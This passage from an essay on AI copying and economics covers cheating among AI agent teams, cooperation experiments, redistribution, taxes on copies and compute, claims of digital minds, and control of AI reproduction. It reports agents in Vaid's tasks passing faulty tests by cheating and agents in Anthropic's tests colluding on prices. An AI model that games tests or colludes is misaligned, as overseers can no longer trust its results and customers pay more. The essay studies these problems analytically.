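A habit that spreads within teams can still die out if teams that have it lose business. Suppose operators copy each honest team w times as fast as each cheating one, and in every round a fraction m of honest teams then pick up cheating from others. If cheating teams never reform, the share of honest teams settles where the gain from faster copying equals the loss to contagion:

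honest share = 1 − m × w / (w − 1)

If this is negative, honest teams disappear.

| Honest teams that turn to cheating each round | Final honest share if operators copy them 25% faster | If operators copy them twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 96% |
| 5% | 75% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 0% | 60% |

Competition between teams helps only if honest teams look better to whoever chooses which teams to copy. In Vaid's tasks, honest code always failed the faulty test, so an operator who picked teams by their test results would have copied the cheats and made the problem worse. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, which would also give honest teams an advantage.

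Habits spread less easily between groups that are isolated from each other. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) describes a model of groups sharing a resource, in which competition between groups favours restraint most when the groups are small and members rarely move between them. AI teams may be much less isolated than human groups if they share memory files, or if their developer trains one model on records from all of them. But an operator can restart an AI team from a copy saved before the cheating began, which no human organization can do.

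In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of group size. They simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three models and told it to act either for the group or for itself. The models' strategies then played games in groups of 4 or 64, and users tended to imitate others who had earned more.

| Game | Users choosing the group's interest, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
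|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Sharing a resource that regrows | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |

The payoff columns run from 0 per cent for the worst possible result to 100 per cent for the best. Willis and colleagues think selection between groups probably explains why small groups did better in the first two games. If half of all users are cooperative, an average of one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators, who do well and attract imitators. A group of 64 cooperators would almost never form by chance.

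But players also lose less by cooperating in small groups. In the public good game, the contributions double and everyone gets an equal share, so a player who gives one unit gets half of it back in a group of 4 but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from selection between groups.

Norms that help a group of AI systems can also hurt everyone else. In Anthropic's tests, three to eight agents sold the same product, each aiming to maximize its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board. If copies set the price of their own work, a norm like this could keep that price above their running cost as long as outsiders couldn't undercut them.

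### Agents outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides some evidence from a more open setting. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month and found that they converged on each community's norms and objected when others broke them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no robust sign that sustained interaction changed how agents behaved. Both results could be true if agents follow a community's norms while they are in it but keep few of them afterwards. That would also fit the weak carry-over in Vaid's experiments.

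No experiment described here measures both the spread of habits between teams and competition between teams in the same population. Vaid's cheaters got no extra copies when their code passed, and the agents in Willis and colleagues' games couldn't communicate. Vallinder and Hughes filled each population with copies of a single model, as did Ashery and colleagues. A team of mixed models might behave quite differently, because a model that reports faulty tests, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, could warn the others before any cheat is recorded as accepted.

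## Could copying be limited, or its gains shared?

In the worked example, 100 people and 39,900 copies each earn 2 dollars an hour, and the economy produces 160,000 dollars an hour. The people earn only 200 dollars of this in total. The copies earn 79,800 dollars, which their operators pay to the companies that supply chips and electricity. The other 80,000 dollars go to the owners of land, buildings and other inputs. A developer whose model is better than its rivals' can also charge a little more than the running cost and keep the difference.

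Governments could allow unlimited copying and share out the owners' income, or they could limit copying to keep wages from falling.

### Who could live well without wages?

Barnett and colleagues, who expect most people to live well on income other than wages, compare the future to Qatar. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce there, but most welfare benefits go only to citizens. Citizens can retire as early as 50, and their minimum pension is worth more than 5,700 dollars a month. Qatar shows that a small group can live well while others do nearly all the work. But it also exports a great deal of natural gas, and its citizens belong to the state that owns the gas. A country that had to buy its AI, chips and energy from abroad would have much less to share.

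Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year. Paying about 270 million adults that amount would cost roughly $40 trillion a year, which is more than the United States produces today but only about 13 per cent of an economy ten times as large.

They concede that people who own almost nothing when wages collapse might starve, though they consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Developed countries spent less than 10 per cent of GDP on social programmes in the early twentieth century and spend 15 to 35 per cent now. But this spending grew while governments and employers needed workers. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* argues that cheap AI labour removes a major reason for states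 to serve their citizens, so it expects less redistribution than today. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that existing powers would become more entrenched.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, answer that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. This is good evidence that people can still receive support after employers stop needing them, but weaker evidence about a world where employers need nobody, because today's pensioners live among workers who expect to be old one day.

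Even among owners, small differences in saving could lead to very large gaps in wealth. Suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year, and two families start with equal wealth. One spends a fifth of its income and the other spends nine tenths. After 50 years the first family is more than 28 times as rich. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality rise indefinitely through this process unless governments redistribute a lot. They also explain why this hasn't happened so far. While capital and labour are complements, the machines that rich people buy make labour scarcer and raise labour's share of income. Once machines can replace labour, buying more of them no longer has this effect.

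*Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, points out that the essay assumes, without saying so, that people will still own most of the capital and invest sensibly, and that others will respect their property however large it gets. Optimists who expect people to live on dividends rely on most of the same assumptions.

### How much would governments have to redistribute?

In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), Alex Tabarrok calculates how large a transfer would keep workers, as a group, as well off as they would have been without AI. The calculation assumes that without AI, output per person would grow by 2 per cent a year and workers would receive 60 per cent of it. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, output after ten years is more than twice what it would have been, and workers need only 28 per cent of it to break even. In general,

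transfer = 60% × (output without AI ÷ output with AI) − labour share

| Scenario after ten years | Growth a year | Labour share | Transfer needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces some workers but adds little output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |
| Human work earns almost nothing | 10% | About 0% | 28% |
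| Human work earns almost nothing | 5% | About 0% | 45% |

Tabarrok gives the first three scenarios, and the last two apply the same formula to a complete collapse of wages. The 5.3 per cent figure is reassuring only if wages still make up nearly a quarter of a much larger total income. With no wages at all, governments would have to transfer more than a quarter of GDP even if growth were very fast, though this share would fall over time, to 13 per cent after 20 years of 10 per cent growth.

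Tabarrok suggests making part of the transfer by taxing spending instead of wages, because owners would then pay more of the bill. If workers do 23 per cent of all spending, each dollar of tax moved from wages to spending leaves them 77 cents better off. American payroll taxes raise about 6 per cent of GDP, but if the labour share falls from 60 to 23 per cent, the same tax rates would raise only about 2.3 per cent. Replacing them would then help workers by about 1.8 per cent of GDP, roughly a third of the 5.3 per cent. People with no wages would gain nothing from the cut and would still pay the new tax, so they would need direct payments.

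The totals also leave out any losses to one group of workers that are offset by gains to another. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, restoring the pay of cognitive workers would take about 9 per cent of GDP every year, which they say has no precedent as compensation for new technology. Tabarrok mentions American unemployment benefits, which reached 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation to slave owners, a single payment of about 5 per cent. Both were well short of that level. Ordinary social spending is a better precedent for the scale, though governments took a century to build it up.

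### Cash, public funds or shares

Trammell and Ho sort proposals for sharing the income by how much control people would get over the capital that earns it:

| Proposal | What people receive | How they influence the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | They vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the government owns | Their government also votes as a shareholder |
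| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders and collect dividends directly |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that can stop some equipment | They can shut production down, as workers do in a strike |

People who rely on basic income have to trust the state to keep paying and companies to keep obeying it, whereas shareholders still have their claim even if the company moves abroad. Trammell and Ho include kill switches mainly to show how far the idea could go, and they warn that a badly designed scheme could endanger critical infrastructure.

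A government could give people cash and let them choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might hand out shares instead. Some people would save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership could protect everyone from a few very rich people, including those who wouldn't have bought shares. And a large fund may be able to make investments that small savers can't. But shares protect people only while they keep them. If 5 per cent of the remaining owners sold all their shares each year, 40 per cent would own nothing after a decade, so most such schemes would need limits on selling.

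Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies on four criteria: agency (how much say people have), welfare, feasibility, and durability if AI develops differently than expected. Their essay comes from the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026 to publish essays on advanced AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, the institute's essays don't represent Google's official view.

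No policy is likely to do best on all four criteria. A government could expand retraining grants next year, but they would be useless if AI could do every job. Universal basic capital would still work in that case, but the government would first have to acquire a large part of the country's companies.

A Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, rates 24 measures and recommends a phased strategy based on a negative income tax, which pays people with low earnings and reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose the government guarantees 20,000 dollars a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar of wages. Someone who earns nothing receives the full amount, someone who earns 20,000 receives 10,000, and payments stop once earnings reach 40,000. Such a tax costs little if wages hold up and expands automatically if they collapse, which makes it attractive when nobody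 knows which will happen. However, the paper's ratings came from an automated system of several agents and aren't evidence of how the policy would work in practice.

AI companies have begun to make proposals too. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) describes sharing the gains widely as harder than producing growth. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends more generous unemployment insurance at first. For the case where AI can replace labour in general, the paper suggests basic income, public wealth funds or shared ownership, along with incentives for firms to displace workers more gradually.

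### What to tax

A tax can change how much there is to share. Suppose one person owns all the land and buildings in the worked example, and the government wants to give everyone about 200 dollars an hour. It could tax each copy 2 dollars an hour, which would double the cost of running one, or take a quarter of the owner's income.

| | No tax | Tax of $2 an hour on each copy | Tax of 25% on land and buildings |
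|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human and AI | 40,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Hourly wage | $2 | $4 | $2 |
| Payment to each person | None | $198 | $200 |
| Wage and payment together | $2 | $202 | $202 |
| Left for the owner after tax | $80,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

People without property do equally well under either tax, but the tax on copies costs the owner twice as much because operators respond by running fewer copies. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Investors who expect heavy taxes may not replace buildings and power stations when they wear out, so the advantage over a tax on copies is clearest for land.

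Similar reasoning applies to AI systems that earn money and reinvest it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that taxing them is like harvesting a natural resource, where taking more now leaves less to grow. Suppose AI capital worth 100 dollars would grow by 20 per cent a year untaxed. If the government takes 15 per cent each year, it receives 15 dollars at first, but the capital grows by only 5 per cent a year. If it takes 5 per cent, it receives 5 dollars at first, but the capital grows by 15 per cent a year, and from the fourteenth year the lower tax brings in more. The best rate therefore depends on how long people are willing to wait, and those who have just lost their wages may not be able to wait 13 years.

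For now, a tax on computing equipment couldn't replace taxes on wages. Epoch AI estimates that American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026. A 20 per cent tax on that investment would raise less than 0.3 per cent of GDP, about a twentieth of what payroll taxes raise.

### Equal shares and equal votes

Sharing the gains gets much harder if AI systems themselves have a claim to them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds that have experiences and whose interests matter as much as a person's. If the state owes every such mind an equal payment, anyone who can create minds cheaply can also create more claims to payment from the state.

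Suppose a country of 400 million people shares out 10 trillion dollars a year equally, so each person receives 25,000 dollars. Suppose also that digital minds, which each cost 1,000 dollars a year to run, are entitled to the same share. Creating one more mind is worthwhile as long as the share exceeds 1,000 dollars, even if the new mind never works. Copying stops when there are 10 billion claimants, 9.6 billion of them digital, and each human's share has fallen to 1,000 dollars.

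| Yearly pool | Yearly cost of running a digital mind | Claimants when copying stops | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $1,000 | 10 billion | $1,000 |
| $20 trillion | $1,000 | 20 billion | $1,000 |
| $10 trillion | $100 | 100 billion | $100 |

Doubling the pool also doubles the number of claimants, so each payment stays the same. Cheaper hardware makes each human poorer. If the digital minds also work, the payment covers part of their running cost, so they can accept wages below that cost and still run. An equal payment would therefore lower human wages as well. A shortage of chips could delay these effects.

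Giving money to whoever benefits most would be even worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the money needed to keep a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few people consider this unfair. By that principle, each human could receive 10,000 dollars and each digital mind 1,000. This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but it doesn't limit the number of claimants. With a budget of 10 trillion dollars, a state could spend 4 trillion on 400 million humans and 6 trillion on 6 billion digital minds. If somebody creates another billion digital minds, the state has to find more money or leave some needs unmet.

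Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on reproduction. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, they argue, societies would restrict the practice, so similar rules for digital minds needn't be discriminatory. The state could issue a fixed number of permits, or require creators to deposit enough money to support each new mind. At 5 per cent interest, a deposit of 20,000 dollars would cover a running cost of 1,000 dollars a year indefinitely. The deposit requirement would also prevent anyone from profiting by creating minds to collect public money.

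Votes raise the same difficulty. With 9.6 billion digital voters and 400 million human ones, the digital minds would have 96 per cent of the votes and could rewrite the rules on payments and property. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who copies themselves might have to share one vote with the copies. If an em made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. This would stop people from winning elections by making copies, but it would leave a billion copies of one person with almost no political protection. It is also unclear whose vote a mind should share if a company designed it from scratch.

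Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both still do very well. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, someone who cared only about total welfare would lose almost nothing of what they value, and humans could still be extremely rich. But for that 0.01 per cent to match everything people have today, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold, which would take about 97 years at 10 per cent a year. Humans would also need some assurance that the digital majority wouldn't take their share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to keep the agreement, and they ask whether designing someone to consent is itself wrong.

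### A minimum wage for copies

To keep human wages up, a government could set a minimum price of 5 dollars an hour for a copy's work, which is what a person in the worked example needs to live. Customers would then employ 6,400 workers instead of 40,000. People would earn 5 dollars an hour, and operators would profit 3 dollars an hour on each copy.

With that much profit at stake, operators would have good reason to break the rule. An operator could run a copy at ten times the usual speed and bill for a single hour, or secretly discount another service. A firm that ran copies for its own use wouldn't pay anyone for their work, so an inspector would have no price to check. To enforce the rule, the government would have to measure how much work copies did, including inside firms.

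A neighbouring country with the same land and population but no minimum wage would produce 160,000 dollars an hour instead of 64,000. After paying to run the copies, its people would have 80,200 dollars to share, compared with 51,400. Its companies could also sell AI work abroad for 2 dollars an hour. The country with the minimum wage would have to block these services at the border, even when foreign firms had built them into ordinary software.

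### Permits and compute taxes

Auctioning permits for 6,300 copies would produce the same 5-dollar wage, but the public could keep the profit. Operators would bid up to 3 dollars an hour for each permit, which would raise 189 dollars an hour for each person. The country would still produce less than a neighbour with no limit on copies.

Inspectors would have trouble counting copies, because one rack can run hundreds of sessions and an operator can replace ten slow ones with one fast one. Permits for a quantity of computing would be harder to evade. Permits for copies would also change which variants spread. Suppose one variant costs 2 dollars an hour to run, and a second costs 3 dollars but does 50 per cent more work. Without permits, neither has an advantage, because both cost the same per unit of work. But if an hour of the first variant's work sells for 5 dollars, an hour of the second's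 sells for 7.50, so each permit earns an hourly profit of 3 dollars with the first variant and 4.50 with the second. Operators would use their permits for the more productive variant, and competition among AI systems would continue.

A tax of 3 dollars on the compute a copy uses in an hour would limit copying to the same extent. To collect it, the government would have to know where the chips were and how heavily their owners used them. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. But companies could build them in a country without the tax, and that country would gain the investment and jobs.

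*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of AI models at the point of sale, so that customers would owe the tax wherever the data centre was. But a firm that ran an open-weight model on its own chips could avoid the tax because it wouldn't buy any tokens. How the government set the tax would also affect which models people used. At the prices given earlier, a tax of 10 dollars per million tokens of output would add 17 per cent to the cost of using Claude Opus 4.7 and 83 per cent to that of the cheaper Kimi K2.6. A tax set as a percentage of the price would raise both costs by the same proportion.

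### Controlling AI reproduction

Müller and colleagues are more concerned about selection than wages. They want central control of AI reproduction, to keep development in the breeder scenario, where people choose which variants to copy. An authority would need to know which systems could start copies of themselves and which modified models were in use. Inspecting only the best-known developers wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

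Anyone with a downloaded model could evade the authority by modifying the model in private and running it on rented machines under another name. A country that refused to join might also develop AI faster, because its systems could test and improve their successors without waiting for permission. Member countries would lose more by obeying as self-improving AI became more valuable.

Bostrom's answer to this kind of competition is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI. With no rival states to benefit from breaking the rules, it could limit copying or support minds that would otherwise lose out to more efficient ones. It would still have to watch for hidden data centres and officials who secretly ran copies. It would also have to remain trustworthy, since nobody outside it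 could correct a mistake or remove a tyrant. That is a very large risk to take to protect wages, though it might seem less excessive to someone who thought competition would eliminate consciousness.

### Would the law have to be global?

Hanson thinks only draconian global law could prevent unlimited copying. Copies can work over the internet, so one country without limits could be enough to defeat the limits in all the others. In the worked example, if that country could run all 40,000 workers' worth of copies, it could supply the whole market at 2 dollars an hour. Other countries could protect human wages only by keeping out the work of its copies.

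But the country would need chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and three firms supply most of their fast memory. A country with only enough chips for 1,000 copies couldn't bring the world price down to 2 dollars by itself. A few governments could therefore limit copying by controlling chip sales, without having to search for copies everywhere. This makes copying much easier to regulate than Hanson's em scenario suggests, at least while the most efficient hardware remains so difficult to make.

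Those governments would have to agree, and at present they compete. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. That gives the countries that control the supply considerable influence, but it also gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Each new country that builds one would also have to agree.

Better software would also weaken a limit on chips. Suppose 1 per cent of the world's chips escape control, and every year better software triples the work a chip can do. After four years, the uncontrolled chips can do 81 times as much as before, or about four fifths of what all the world's chips can do today. Human wages could therefore fall even if inspectors kept the uncontrolled share at 1 per cent. To hold wages steady, inspectors would have to keep reducing the number of uncontrolled chips, or governments would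 have to restrict the software as well.
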